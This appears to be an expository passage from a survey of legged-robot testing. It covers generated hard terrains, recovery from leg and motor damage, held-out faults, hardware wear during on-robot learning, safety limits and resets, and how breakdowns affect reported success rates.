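Instead of choosing new types by hand, a tester can have a program look for terrains that the policy can't handle. Esquerre-Pourtère, Kim and Park (2025), in *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm*, did this for a simulated Cassie, a two-legged robot whose policy had trained on stairs, slopes, random bumps and separate obstacles. Their search works as follows:

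1. The program proposes 200 terrains, each 16 meters long and 8 meters wide. Each terrain consists of eight raised or sunken shapes, with eight numbers for the position, size, steepness, rotation and height of each shape, or 64 numbers in total.
2. The robot tries to cross each terrain 20 times, starting from slightly different states.
3. The program adds up five penalties, for errors in forward speed, sideways speed and turning, for hard foot impacts, and for stumbles. It also notes whether the robot's pelvis ever hit the ground.
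4. It works out what share of the total came from each penalty and files the terrain under that combination. A terrain where the robot mostly stumbles therefore goes in a different place from one where it mostly veers off course.
5. If two terrains belong in the same place, the program keeps the one with the higher score.
6. It uses the results to propose the next 200 terrains, and repeats the process 1,000 times.

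The score in the fifth step is

mean penalties − standard deviations of the penalties − 2u

where u is the share of the 20 runs without a pelvis collision (or zero if the pelvis never hit the ground in any of them). The first term favors difficult terrains. The other two favor terrains on which the robot fails in the same way every time, so that a tester can reproduce the failure.

The search took about eight hours on two graphics cards and produced 930 terrains. On 598 of them, the robot's pelvis hit the ground at least once in the 20 runs. One terrain revealed that the robot consistently turned to one side on a narrow platform, but only if the platform had a particular width. Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues had not expected this and doubt that hand-made terrains alone would have exposed it. Training had already included raised obstacles, so a policy can have a serious weakness on terrain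 close to what it was trained on.

The 930 terrains can't be used to estimate how often the policy fails. The program proposed 200,000 terrains, but it chose later ones in response to earlier failures and kept at most one for each combination of penalties. An estimate would require terrains from a source that does not depend on the policy. An earlier project, *Generating a Terrain-Robustness Benchmark for Legged Locomotion* (2022), aimed for something closer to this, a common set of realistic generated terrains for statistically comparing the robustness of different policies.

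The search is also limited to terrain that can be encoded in its 64 numbers. It can produce bumps, hollows and platforms, but Wang and colleagues point out that it can't produce separate supports such as stepping stones. However, the search doesn't need access to the policy's internals, so an independent tester could run it on a developer's finished system.

Developers can also train on the terrains that such a search finds, and Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues report that this improved their policies. *FCTS* (Parameswaran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes this a routine part of training. Its program runs a policy 512 times on a fixed set of validation terrains and finds where the robot most often stops. A language model then receives the local height map, the robot's posture and the cause of the failure, and writes new training terrains that reproduce the problem and vary it. Half of the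 next round of training uses these terrains, and the other half uses older ones so that the policy doesn't forget what it has learned.

Here the terrains that reveal failures also shape the training, so they can't serve as a final test. Parameswaran and colleagues therefore held out other courses built from scans of real construction sites. Their method had a success rate of 85.8% on a medium-difficulty course, compared with 28.4% for the best rival method. On a hard course, it was 44.7%, compared with 14.9%. However, these courses come from only two sites.

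### Training on a copy of the test terrain

The method in *TTT-Parkour* (2026) uses test-time training (TTT) to train a policy deliberately on the test terrain. Wang and colleagues describe a system that reconstructs the real terrain in simulation, continues training an existing policy there, and then runs the new policy on the real terrain. They tested it with a humanoid robot on indoor obstacles.

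This measures a different ability from zero-shot generalization. A zero-shot test measures J(π, c), the performance of a policy π that was final before it met condition c. Test-time training measures

J(T(π, ĉ), c)

where ĉ is the reconstructed copy of the terrain and T is the additional training. The result depends on how accurate the copy is and how long the training lasts, as well as on the original policy. If the copy were perfect, the final policy would face no new terrain at all. Suppose that a policy crosses an obstacle in 30% of runs before the additional training and 90% afterwards. Its zero-shot success rate is 30%, and the 60-point improvement measures adaptation.

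A policy can adjust to its surroundings and still produce zero-shot results. The RMA policy of Kumar and colleagues adapts as it walks, but its networks stay the same during the test.

A user may need only adaptation. A robot that inspects the same factory every day has time for a scan and extra training before its first round, but a robot searching a collapsed building may have no chance to scan the ground before crossing it. Parameswaran and colleagues report that even training directly on a reconstruction of the target site does not reliably produce a policy that can cross the site.

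A blind test could also measure adaptation. The organizers would hide the terrain until the test starts, limit the time for scanning and training, and forbid manual changes to the software. They would score the policy before and after the additional training, then rerun it on terrains it could already cross to check whether it had lost any earlier skills.

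## Robots tested with damaged legs and motors

A robot that loses a motor undergoes a distribution shift even on familiar ground, because the leg no longer responds to the policy's commands as it did before. Researchers create this shift deliberately by cutting the power to a joint, locking it or removing part of a leg. Unlike accidental wear, deliberate damage lets them choose the fault, start it at a known moment and repeat it.

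Faults, like terrain, come in classes. Listed faults are those the developers included in training, and unlisted faults are those they left out. Results on listed faults show only how well a robot copes with damage its developers foresaw, so evidence about unforeseen damage has to come from unlisted faults.

### A map of gaits built before the damage

Earlier robots recovered from damage by diagnosing the fault and switching to a plan prepared for it. This fails if the diagnosis is wrong or there is no suitable plan. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, instead prepared thousands of different gaits for a six-legged robot and had it search for one that still worked after damage.

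They built this collection, or map, by simulating an undamaged robot on flat ground. In each gait, 36 numbers set how far and when the joints swing. The program sorts gaits by the share of time each leg spends on the ground, using five levels from 0 to 100%. With six legs, this gives 5⁶ = 15,625 slots. The program simulates each gait for five seconds to measure its speed and keeps only the fastest in each slot, much as Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues' search kept only the highest-scoring terrain of each kind. Of the 40 million gaits it tries, the first 400 are random and the rest are randomly altered copies of stored gaits.

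Building the map took about two weeks on a 16-core computer and filled about 13,000 slots. The map includes gaits that hardly use a particular leg, which an undamaged robot would have little reason to choose. The simulations used to build it didn't include a broken leg, so none of the damage in the later tests was anticipated.

### How the damaged robot chooses a gait

When the robot's speed drops by more than a set amount, it starts testing gaits from the map. Each test corrects the predicted speed of the tested gait and, to a lesser degree, of similar gaits:

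μ(x) = P(x) + kᵀK⁻¹(m − p)

Here μ(x) is the new prediction for gait x, and P(x) is its speed in simulation. The list m contains the speeds measured on the damaged robot, and p contains the simulated speeds of the same gaits. The list k contains the similarity between x and each tested gait, and the matrix K contains the similarities among the tested gaits, plus a small allowance for measurement noise. Similarity is 1 for gaits with identical ground-contact times and approaches 0 as the difference between those times grows.

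After a single test, of gait a, the formula reduces (ignoring noise) to

μ(x) = P(x) + k(x, a) × (measured speed of a − simulated speed of a)

The robot next tests the gait with the highest value of μ(x) + 0.05σ(x), where σ(x) is the uncertainty of the prediction. The second term slightly favors gaits unlike those already tested. The search ends when the highest measured speed is at least 90% of the highest current prediction.

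In an invented example, a robot has just lost its middle left leg and has only three gaits in its map. Gaits A and B both depend on that leg, and C hardly uses it.

| Gait | Simulated speed (m/s) | Similarity to A | Prediction after testing A | Prediction plus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.38 | 0.8 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.32 |

All three predictions are equally uncertain at first, so the robot tests A, the fastest in simulation. A reaches only 0.10 meters per second, 0.30 less than predicted. The prediction for B falls by 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.24, and the one for C by only 0.03. The robot skips B and tests C, which reaches 0.26. No other gait now has a higher prediction, so the search ends. In the full map, one test substantially changes the predictions for about 10% of the gaits, so the robot doesn't have to try thousands of them.

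### How well the search worked

Cully and colleagues ran 40 experiments on the real robot in each of six conditions. They compared the results with those of a standard hand-designed gait that always keeps three legs on the ground.

| Condition | Hand-designed gait (m/s) | After the search, median (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
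| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair of a leg tip | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In the four conditions with unrepaired damage, the search took a median of 66 seconds and eight tests. The slowest 5% of these searches took more than 134 seconds, although adaptation takes less than two minutes according to the paper's summary.

The hand-designed gait cannot adapt, so its low speeds show how serious the damage was, not how good the search is. Simulations in which the team removed each leg in turn give a more informative comparison. After 17 tests, the full method reached 0.26 meters per second. Testing gaits picked at random from the map reached 0.21, and a similar search without a map reached only 0.04. Most of the recovery therefore came from already having a varied set of good gaits, and choosing the tests well added about a quarter to the speed.

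The method fails if the map has no suitable gait. The team also tried it on a robotic arm with 14 kinds of joint damage. The arm always reached its target with 12 kinds, but with the other two it did so only 60% and 80% of the time, because the movements it needed lay outside the map. The walking robot's 160 experiments with unrepaired damage covered four kinds of damage that the team chose, so the sample size for a claim about other kinds is four.

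### Inferring the fault while walking

A robot that searches for a new gait after damage has to stop work and try gaits that may fail. Other methods adjust continuously, inferring what has changed from the robot's most recent movements.

An early example is a small six-legged robot in Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues (2018), *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning*. Its software uses a learned model to predict how the robot will move in response to each command, and chooses commands accordingly. At every time step, the software corrects the model's parameters θ to fit the last M steps:

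θ′ = θ + ψ∇L(θ)

where L(θ) is the average log-probability that the model gave to the movements in those steps, ∇L(θ) is the direction in which θ must change to raise it, and ψ sets the size of the correction. Training looks for a starting θ from which one such correction gives good predictions of the next few steps under many different conditions.

The software makes the same kind of correction whether or not anything has broken, so it doesn't have to detect a fault. Nagabandi and colleagues report that the robot adapts in less than a second. They trained the real robot on carpet, styrofoam and turf, then tested it on new slopes and with a missing leg, a fault that was not part of its training.

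*LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) keeps the network's parameters fixed during the test and gives the network a long memory. The policy can use up to about 18 seconds of experience, including earlier attempts that ended in a fall, while the RMA policy of Kumar and colleagues estimates its conditions from the last half second. The team trained LocoFormer on about 100,000 computer-generated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels. The policy never receives a description of its body, so it has to infer what the body can do from its first movements, which is much the same problem that a damaged robot presents.

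The team locked one knee of a walking Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. The robot tipped forward, shifted its weight onto the other three legs and could walk again after 2 to 3 seconds. After the team cut off its lower legs, the robot stepped in place, then began to swing its thighs further and moved forward after 7 to 8 seconds, though a figure caption gives "tens of seconds" for the same test. The robot also learned to walk on stilts that made its legs longer, relative to its body, than any in training.

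Training included no three-legged robots and no robots without lower legs, so these faults were held out. However, training did vary joint limits and motor settings widely, and a locked knee may resemble a joint with a very narrow range. Liu and colleagues present the damage tests as demonstrations and do not give trial counts.

The paper's success figures come from simulations of ten intact commercial robots that were not in the training set. On average, LocoFormer covered 96% of the distance to a goal, compared with 99% for policies trained on each particular robot. These results are good evidence that the policy can control unfamiliar bodies, but they don't measure how often it succeeds after sudden damage, when the robot is already moving and may fall before the policy has enough data to adapt.

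### Training on a list of faults

Much of the recent work includes the faults in training. In *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion*, Turrisi, Pali and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for a Go2 under four conditions: no fault, left front leg disabled, left hind leg disabled, and both hind legs disabled. Their policy has a separate small network, or expert, for each condition. Another network estimates the current fault from recent sensor readings and activates the matching expert.

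The conditions require very different movements. With one leg disabled, the reward encourages the robot to keep its center of mass above the other three feet. With both hind legs disabled, the robot has to drag its body, so the team switched off the usual reward for holding the body at a certain height.

The team compared this design with a single network trained on the same four conditions, using 8,192 simulated robots. The two scored about the same without a fault, but the experts scored higher under every fault, with the largest advantage when both hind legs were disabled. The smallest version of the experts, with 32 units per layer, performed about as well as a single network with 128 units per layer. These scores are training rewards and don't measure how often the robots fell.

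All four test conditions were also in training. Turrisi and colleagues left out faults on the right side because the robot is nearly symmetrical and they expected mirror-image behavior. That is a reasonable way to choose experiments, but the fault estimator can output only those four conditions. If the right front leg failed, the software would have to activate an expert trained for a different condition. LittleDog's hand-written rules had the same weakness when a terrain board belonged to an unannounced class, although the robot in this study estimates the label itself.

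*Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (Gravina, Rossini and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy for Kyon, a 68 kg four-legged robot. A heavy robot cannot avoid a fall by stepping very quickly as easily as a light one can, so the policy also controls how often the robot steps. In training, one of the 12 joints lost torque at a random moment. The simulator at first left the joint 25% of its normal torque, then reduced this to zero as the policy improved.

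The policy infers the fault, without a fault label, from its last three sets of sensor readings, which arrive 50 times a second. Using two sets instead of one brought most of the improvement, and using more than three added little.

For the main evaluation, the team ran 1,024 simulated robots for each trained policy and cut the power to a random joint after five seconds. They measured how long each robot stayed up, to a maximum of 20 seconds, and how closely it followed the commanded velocity. Knee faults were generally the hardest to handle. The faults and the stepped terrain were the same as in training, so this part of the study measures fault tolerance under conditions the policies had already seen.

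Training with faults may not be enough by itself. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, simulated a Go2 and the two-legged Cassie with one to eight weakened joints. Their policy estimates how much strength each joint has left. On flat ground, the Go2 earned an average reward of 36.1 with these estimates, 18.2 with a policy trained on the same faults without them, and 12.4 with a policy trained without faults.

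The paper also reports a 928% gain for Cassie with six to eight weakened joints. The reward rose from 3.94 to 40.50, so the percentage is large mainly because the policy trained without faults hardly worked. Baseline-normalized scores in LAGR had the same problem on courses where the baseline did badly. The new policy did no better than the one trained without faults in about 16% of all Cassie test conditions.

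### Testing faults that were not on the list

The most direct hardware comparison between listed and unlisted faults comes from Zhong, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *FT-WBC*. They mounted an arm on a Go2 and trained its policy only with weakened motors. They then had the real robot pick an object off the ground and place it on tables of three heights, with 20 trials for each height and fault. Adding up the three heights gives these totals:

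| Fault | In training? | Stayed upright | Placed the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor partly weakened | Yes | 59 of 60 | 53 of 60 |
| Motor without power | Yes | 55 of 60 | 47 of 60 |
| Joint locked | No | 50 of 60 | 39 of 60 |

A locked joint differs mechanically from a weak one because it can hold weight but cannot bend. The robot still stayed upright in 83% of the locked-joint trials. One reason may be that the fault estimator identifies the faulty joint but not the type of fault, so its output can be useful for a type it was not trained on.

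It's less clear how much of the drop came from the fault being unlisted. If the true success rates were equal, a difference as large as that between 47 and 39 placements would still occur by chance about one time in ten. Which joint was damaged may also matter. The paper's examples include a partially weakened hip, a thigh joint without power and a locked calf joint. In simulation, robots survived 67 to 69% of the time when a calf joint lost all power, compared with 88 to 90% for a hip. If the hardware trials used the joints in these examples, the locked joint was also one where damage is harder to handle. Testing all three faults on the same joint would separate the effect of the joint from the effect of the fault being unlisted.

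*Higher-Order Morphology Priors for Quadruped Reinforcement Learning Under Actuator Degradation* (You, Shamsi and colleagues, 2026) held out pairs of motor faults. Its simulated four-legged robot, a Unitree Go1, has 12 motors and therefore 66 possible pairs. The team trained on 44 pairs and tested on the other 22. This is combinatorial interpolation in Kirk and colleagues' sense, because each motor had very probably failed alongside a different motor in training.

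The team trained two versions of five kinds of network, one with faults in training and one without. On the held-out pairs, a standard network stayed up in 69% of runs after training only on a healthy robot, and in 88% after training on the other pairs. For a network whose structure follows the robot's legs and trunk, the figures were 60% and 94%. The structured network therefore did worse than the standard one when training included no faults, but better when it included similar ones. Developers who compare designs only on the faults they listed can choose the wrong one for damage they did not foresee. The paper gives no results for the 44 training pairs, so readers cannot calculate the generalization gap.

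Fault training also made the standard network worse at following commands on a healthy robot. When You and colleagues tested it, the healthy robot never fell after either kind of training, but the error in following the commanded velocity was 0.306 after fault training and 0.052 after healthy training. Most robots are healthy most of the time, so a fault test should include runs without a fault and measure more than whether the robot falls.

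### What recovery time measures

Recovery time is a useful measure for damage because a robot that needs a minute to recover may roll down a hill before then, but the published times end at different points. Cully and colleagues report 66 seconds until the search meets its stopping rule, and Liu and colleagues report 2 to 3 seconds until the robot walks again. Zhong and colleagues report about 0.05 seconds, but that is the time their software takes to locate the faulty joint, before the robot has regained its balance.

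The stopping rule in the gait search is also relative. Predictions fall as tests go badly, so the search can end with a slow gait if nothing better seems available. This makes a recovery time hard to interpret without the speed the robot recovered to. With one leg missing, the median robot recovered to 0.21 meters per second, about two thirds of its healthy speed.

A tester could time recovery from the moment of the fault until the robot has held, say, 60% of its earlier speed for five seconds. The tester would also need to count separately the runs that never reach this level, because the average recovery time leaves them out. A robot that recovers quickly in six runs out of ten and falls in the other four would still have an excellent average.

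### A fault on unfamiliar ground

Most of these studies change one thing at a time, but outside the laboratory, a motor may well fail on ground that is also new to the policy.

| Study | Fault in the test | In training? | Ground in the fault tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cully and colleagues | Shortened, unpowered or missing legs | No | Flat; new slopes in simulation |
| Turrisi and colleagues | One or two disabled legs | Yes | Rough in simulation; rocky or flat in reality |
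| Gravina and colleagues | One joint without power | Yes | Familiar and new in simulation; flat in reality |
| You and colleagues | Two weakened or dead motors | In other pairs | Flat, simulation only |
| Zhang and colleagues | One to eight weakened joints | Yes | Flat and rough, simulation only |

The largest combined test is Cully and colleagues' simulation of a six-legged robot that loses a leg and has to walk on a slope. They removed each leg in turn and tried slopes from 20 degrees downhill to 20 degrees uphill, with 480 runs on each slope. The map came from an undamaged robot on flat ground, so both the damage and the slope were new. On slopes of up to 10 degrees, the robot found gaits faster than 0.2 meters per second in fewer than 15 tests. On steeper slopes, it was slower and needed more tests. The team attributes this mainly to the robot's deliberately simple gaits, which cannot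 keep the legs vertical on a slope.

Gravina and colleagues combined listed faults with new terrain in a second simulator. Their robot, Kyon, climbed stairs after losing power in a front hip joint, and crossed a 13-degree ramp backward after losing power in a rear knee. The stairs differed only slightly from those in training. Their steps were 10 cm high, between the training heights of 8 and 12 cm, but 10 cm shallower from front to back than any in training. The ramp is the stronger test because training included only steps and flat corridors. The team shows individual runs and gives no success rate. Kyon had no system for sensing terrain in these experiments, so the team tested the real robot only on flat ground, with the policy's terrain input set to zero.

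Turrisi and colleagues tested a damaged robot on real rough ground. An operator used a joystick to drive the healthy Go2 across rocks, drove it back over flat ground with both hind legs disabled, and then drove it over the same rocks with one hind leg disabled. However, the policy had trained on rough ground with this fault, and the paper describes only one sequence of runs.

Testing faults and terrain separately doesn't show how the two interact. Suppose a robot completes 95% of runs when healthy on familiar ground, 85% with a fault on familiar ground, and 80% when healthy on new ground. If the fault and the terrain each reduced success by a fixed proportion, the robot would complete 0.85 × 0.80 / 0.95, or about 72%, of runs with both. The true figure could be far lower, since a robot on three legs has less room to correct a bad step, and new ground may cause bad steps more often. A tester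 can find out only by running all four combinations, with enough different terrains and faults.

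## Wear and breakage when robots learn by trial and error

A robot that learns on its own hardware can wear out gradually, and its developers may not notice until a part fails, whereas researchers who damage a robot on purpose know when the fault began. Each fall delays the work and sometimes breaks a part. Wear also changes the robot's body while it collects data, and a breakdown can end a run before researchers can see its result.

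### Learning to jump on LittleDog

Stanford's LittleDog robot failed dozens of times while learning its front-leg jump. To climb a large step, it shifts its weight backward to unload its front legs, lifts them, and shifts forward again before it tips over. It flips over if it shifts too far back, and its front legs miss the step if it doesn't shift far enough. It would have been very hard to build a model accurate enough to predict the right distance, so Kolter and Ng had the robot learn the distance by trial and error.

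The policy calculates the backward shift u as a weighted sum of five numbers:

u = θ·φ

where φ holds the robot's current shift, its forward speed, its pitch, the rate at which it is pitching and a constant, and θ holds the weights. After each attempt, the software adjusts the weights by a small step α:

- if the robot flipped backward, θ ← θ − αφ
- if its front legs missed the step, θ ← θ + αφ
- if the jump succeeded, θ stays the same

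The paper prints the two signs the other way round, which gives the same rule if a backward shift counts as negative. After a failure, the next shift from the same starting position changes by α(φ·φ), always in the direction that corrects the error. The software only needs to know which way the attempt failed.

The robot failed 28 times before it first climbed all three steps of the test obstacle, and 59 times before the learning settled. It then climbed the whole obstacle at the first attempt in 13 of 20 trials. In most of the other seven, it missed a step, and it typically succeeded when it tried again. If the three jumps were independent and equally hard, a 65% success rate on the whole obstacle would mean about 87% per jump. Thirteen successes in 20 trials support a lower bound of 44% on the success rate for the whole obstacle, and this bound applies only to the steps the robot had practiced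 on.

Kolter and Ng consider this far better than anything they had programmed by hand. They don't say how long the training took or whether any of the 59 failures damaged the robot. The same failures would be much harder on a robot like Kyon, which is over 20 times as heavy.

### Differences between robots, and changes in one robot

Kalakrishnan and colleagues at USC found that a lunge tuned on one LittleDog did not necessarily suit another, because the robots differed in center of gravity and friction. They therefore developed a calibration procedure in which each robot performs a series of lunges and the software estimates the best settings for that robot. Calibration adds some wear, but without it, the result of a test on a second robot would depend both on whether the software can handle the terrain and on whether its settings fit the robot.

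A single robot also changes over time. In *Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning for Fast Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2004), three Sony Aibo robot dogs shared the work of learning one gait. Kohl and Stone note that cumulative wear can make supposedly identical Aibos differ significantly. They expected that training each robot separately might make it faster still, though a gait learned that way would be tuned to one robot at one stage of its wear.

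Drift can also distort the learning. If a worn joint slows a robot by 10 mm per second over an afternoon, a gait tried at the end will look 10 mm per second worse than an equally good one tried at the start. Many learning algorithms also train repeatedly on old data, some of which was collected before the joint wore down. A simple check is to run a fixed reference gait at the start and end of each session, much as LAGR's testers ran the baseline code on every course. If the reference gait has slowed down, the robot's body or the floor has changed.

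### Training times and human help

Kohl and Stone's Aibos learned by timing themselves as they walked between pairs of landmarks. Twelve numbers, such as the height of each foot's path and the time the foot spent on the ground, defined the gait. In each round, the robots tried 15 small random variations of the current gait, three times each, and the software moved the 12 numbers in the direction that had increased the speed. After 23 rounds, or just over 1,000 crossings in about three hours, the gait reached 291 mm per second, compared with 245 for the team's best hand-tuned gait.

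Random starting values for the gait often led to violent movements and frequent mechanical failures. Starting from a roughly hand-tuned gait gave the best result, while a finely tuned one reached only 260 mm per second because the search first had to escape a local optimum. The three-hour figure leaves out the human work on the starting gait and the robots' failures in earlier attempts. During the successful training, the only human work was changing the batteries about once an hour.

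In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the Minitaur, a four-legged robot with eight motors, learned to walk without a prepared gait. It needed 160,000 control steps, spread over about 400 runs of up to 10 seconds. The session lasted two hours, but at 50 steps per second the robot moved for only 53 minutes. Resets and other interruptions took up the rest. If the step and run counts are exact, the average run lasted 8 seconds and at least 80 runs ended early, presumably mostly because the robot fell. A person had to reset it whenever it fell or ran out of space. The team names this dependence on manual resets as one of two critical problems, along with the lack of a safety layer, which larger robots would need.

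Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, aimed to remove most of the human work from training. Their Minitaur robot learned forward and backward walking in the same training session. Before each run, a scheduler chose the direction that led toward the center of the training area, so the robot walked itself back. On flat ground, it learned both gaits in 1.5 hours. Two of the three training sessions needed no human intervention, and the third needed two resets when the robot got stuck in a corner. Training took 5.5 hours on a soft mattress and 4.5 hours on a doormat with crevices. These surfaces required 20 to 30 manual resets, mostly because the training areas were smaller.

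In *A Walk in the Park*, the Unitree A1 trained separately on foam tiles, a memory foam mattress, bark mulch, a lawn and a hiking trail. It needed about 20 minutes on each surface, including 17 minutes of data collection. The team repeated the training four times on the tiles, and the robot learned to walk every time. It fell much less often on the mattress than on the tiles, but its feet caught in the mattress's fabric cover.

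| Study | Robot | Training time | Human help | Falls on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolter and Ng | LittleDog | Not given | Not given | 59 failed jumps, including missed steps |
| Kohl and Stone | Three Aibos | About 3 hours | Battery changes | Not given |
| *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* | Minitaur | About 2 hours | Over 100 resets, according to Ha, Xu and colleagues | Not given |
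| Ha, Xu and colleagues | Minitaur | 1.5 to 5.5 hours | 0 to 2 resets on flat ground, 20 to 30 elsewhere | Not given |
| *A Walk in the Park* | A1 | About 20 minutes per surface | Lifting the robot to redirect it, no count | Not given |

None of the five papers counts repairs, although a companion paper, *Machine Learning for Fast Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Kohl and Stone, 2004), lists hardware repairs among the reasons training data from robots are scarce. Without repair counts, the methods are hard to compare. A robot that learns in 20 minutes but breaks a leg may cost its developers more than one that takes two hours and stays intact. Training time also gives little information about the sessions that developers abandoned because something broke.

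### How developers protect a learning robot

The Minitaur and A1 studies used similar protections, and a typical training run with all of them would go like this:

1. The software keeps the policy's target angle for each joint within an allowed range and may smooth it to prevent jerky movements.
2. The motor controller uses low gains, which limit the torque, so the leg yields when it hits something.
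3. Sensors measure how far the trunk tilts. If it tilts too far, the run ends.
4. A separate recovery controller stands the robot up.
5. The scheduler chooses a direction that keeps the robot in the training area, and the next run begins.

Each of these steps also changes what the policy experiences. The A1's policy could move one joint of each leg by at most 0.2 radians from its default angle and the other two by at most 0.4, or about 23 degrees. In simulation, the policy learned nothing without this limit. But a robot with restricted joints may be unable to lift its foot onto a high step. If it fails on a high step in a later test, the developers need to check whether the policy or the safety limit caused the failure.

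Ha, Xu and colleagues smoothed the Minitaur's commands with a filter to reduce wear on the motors. In the simulations for *A Walk in the Park*, a similar filter slowed learning, because the result of a command then depended on earlier commands as well. A filter that reduces motor wear per minute could therefore lengthen training.

A tilt limit can be a hard stop or part of the learning objective. The A1's runs ended when its trunk rolled or pitched by more than 30 degrees. Ha, Xu and colleagues instead set limits of 15 degrees for pitch and 30 for roll, and trained the policy to maximize

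reward + λ × min(15° − |pitch|, 30° − |roll|)

summed over the run. The second term is negative when the robot exceeds either limit. The algorithm raises λ while the robot keeps exceeding the limits and lowers it once the robot stays within them, so the developers don't have to find the right penalty by trial and error on the hardware. In simulation, this method reached a successful policy after about 40 falls, compared with more than 100 without any safety term. A well-chosen fixed penalty led to even fewer falls, but finding it would have required many training sessions. A penalty 100 times as large made the robot's walking much worse.

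If training runs end whenever the robot tilts more than 30 degrees, the policy gets little data on what to do beyond that angle. If the developers remove the limit for a test on steep or slippery ground, the robot may enter states that its training excluded. If they keep the limit, a run that ends at 31 degrees counts as a failure even though the robot might have recovered its balance.

A badly chosen reward can also damage a real robot, whereas in simulation it only wastes computing time. The A1's first reward measured forward speed relative to the robot's own body, and the robot learned to dive onto its head, because a quick fall forward counted as fast movement by that measure. The team then measured speed along the ground instead.

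### Recovery and automatic resets

The Minitaur took more than 12 seconds to get up at each reset, longer than an entire training run. Ha, Xu and colleagues designed its stand-up movement by hand, which was fairly easy for such a simple robot. The A1 used a learned recovery policy from an earlier project.

Recovery is harder for humanoids. *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026) reports that a policy for the Unitree H1-2 recovered from randomized starting poses and falls in 93.4% of attempts, but its hardware experiments are preliminary. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a policy meant to reduce damage from the fall itself. A researcher pushed over a Unitree G1 that was walking in place, and the team switched to the falling policy at the moment of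 the push. The robot braced itself with its limbs in a triangle. During ordinary training, software would have to detect the fall in time to switch policies.

With either kind of recovery, a test of the whole robot measures two policies and the switch between them. The robot can complete more runs even if the walking policy's fall rate stays the same, so a report should give both the fall rate and the completion rate.

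Automatic resets also narrow the range of starting conditions. If every run begins from the same standing pose, the policy gets little practice at starting with one foot in a hole. A reset device can also become part of the task. In *Robot Trains Robot* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a small humanoid walks on a treadmill while a robot arm holds it by four elastic ropes attached to its shoulders. When the humanoid leans too far or pulls hard on the ropes, the arm lifts it and a new run begins. The arm follows the humanoid's horizontal movements, whereas the usual fixed frame would drag on the humanoid and limit the data it can collect.

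The humanoid, ToddlerBot, is 56 cm tall and weighs 3.4 kg, and its motors can run for over an hour without overheating. The team first trained its policy in 1,000 simulated environments with different physical properties. On the real robot, they froze the policy's network and adjusted only a short list of numbers that represents those properties. Twenty minutes of this training doubled the robot's walking speed. With this kind of pretraining, most of the falls happen in simulation, but the real robot can learn less, because adjusting those numbers can only bring out gaits that the frozen network can already produce.

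Over 50,000 control steps, the arm moved down by 2 cm, which reduced its support to almost nothing, so conditions changed during training. When Hu and colleagues compared versions of their method, they fixed the arm at its lowest height, with the ropes still attached. The comparison is fair, but a claim about walking without the arm would need a test without the ropes.

### What falling would cost a full-size humanoid

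Four-legged robots now learn quickly enough that falls are manageable, and *Gait in Eight* (2025) continues this work on learning directly on the robot. Humanoids fall far more often while they learn. In *STRIDE*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) trained simulated Unitree G1 and Booster T1 humanoids with a reward that needs only the robot's inertial sensor. Both learned to walk from about 13 minutes of data, falling about 440 times on average. Without the method's two main components, stiffer joints and mirrored copies of the data, they fell over 2,000 times on average and learned to walk in only half of the runs.

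In the runs that succeeded, 99% of the falls happened before the robot could walk, so a method that learns faster also falls less. Even so, if each reset took 12 seconds, as on the much simpler Minitaur, 440 falls would add 88 minutes of resets to the 13 minutes of data, and 2,000 falls would add nearly seven hours.

The simulation counts falls but doesn't measure the damage they cause. Stiff joints reduced the number of falls in *STRIDE*, while the Minitaur team chose soft ones for safety. On a real humanoid, stiff joints might mean fewer but harder impacts, and only hardware trials can show whether stiff or soft joints break fewer parts. Bohlinger and Peters plan such trials on both robots.

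### When an interrupted run is not a failure

A learning algorithm has to decide what an interruption means. Suppose that the robot earns a reward of 1 at every step, and that each future reward counts for 99% as much as the one before it. If the robot keeps walking, the total is

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100

When the robot falls, it earns no further rewards, so its last step is worth only that step's reward of 1. The software also stopped the run when the Minitaur approached the edge of its training area, even though nothing was wrong with its walking. Ha, Xu and colleagues therefore had the algorithm add an estimate of the rewards the robot would have earned by continuing, which made the last step worth about 100. If the algorithm had treated the edge like a fall, that step would have been worth 1, and the robot might have learned to walk slowly, because faster gaits reach the edge sooner.

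*A Walk in the Park* used a simpler rule. When a person lifted the A1 to turn it around, training continued with a reward of zero. With the numbers above, a five-second lift at 20 steps per second would reduce the value of the step before it from 100 to about 37. The policy had no information about the robot's position, so it could not learn to stay away from the edge, and the lifts mostly added noise to its value estimates. The robot learned to walk anyway, but the rule would be riskier if lifts were frequent.

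Breakdowns also affect which algorithms are practical. Kohl and Stone point out that their method can use results from any robot in any order, whereas the downhill simplex method, which they also tried, would need a way to repeat trials interrupted by a battery change. Their software kept the results on a separate computer, so they were not lost when a robot broke.

### Counting breakdowns in the results

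The same decision comes up when developers report a success rate. Suppose that a robot attempts ten runs over a course. It finishes seven and falls in one, and in the other two a part breaks before the outcome is clear. The success rate is

7/10 = 70% if the breakdowns count as failures

7/8 = 87.5% if they don't count at all

The first figure is the right one for someone who needs the robot to reach the other side, because a broken motor strands it just as a fall does. It is also the right one for judging the policy if the policy caused the breakdowns, for example by making the robot stamp its feet until a gear cracked.

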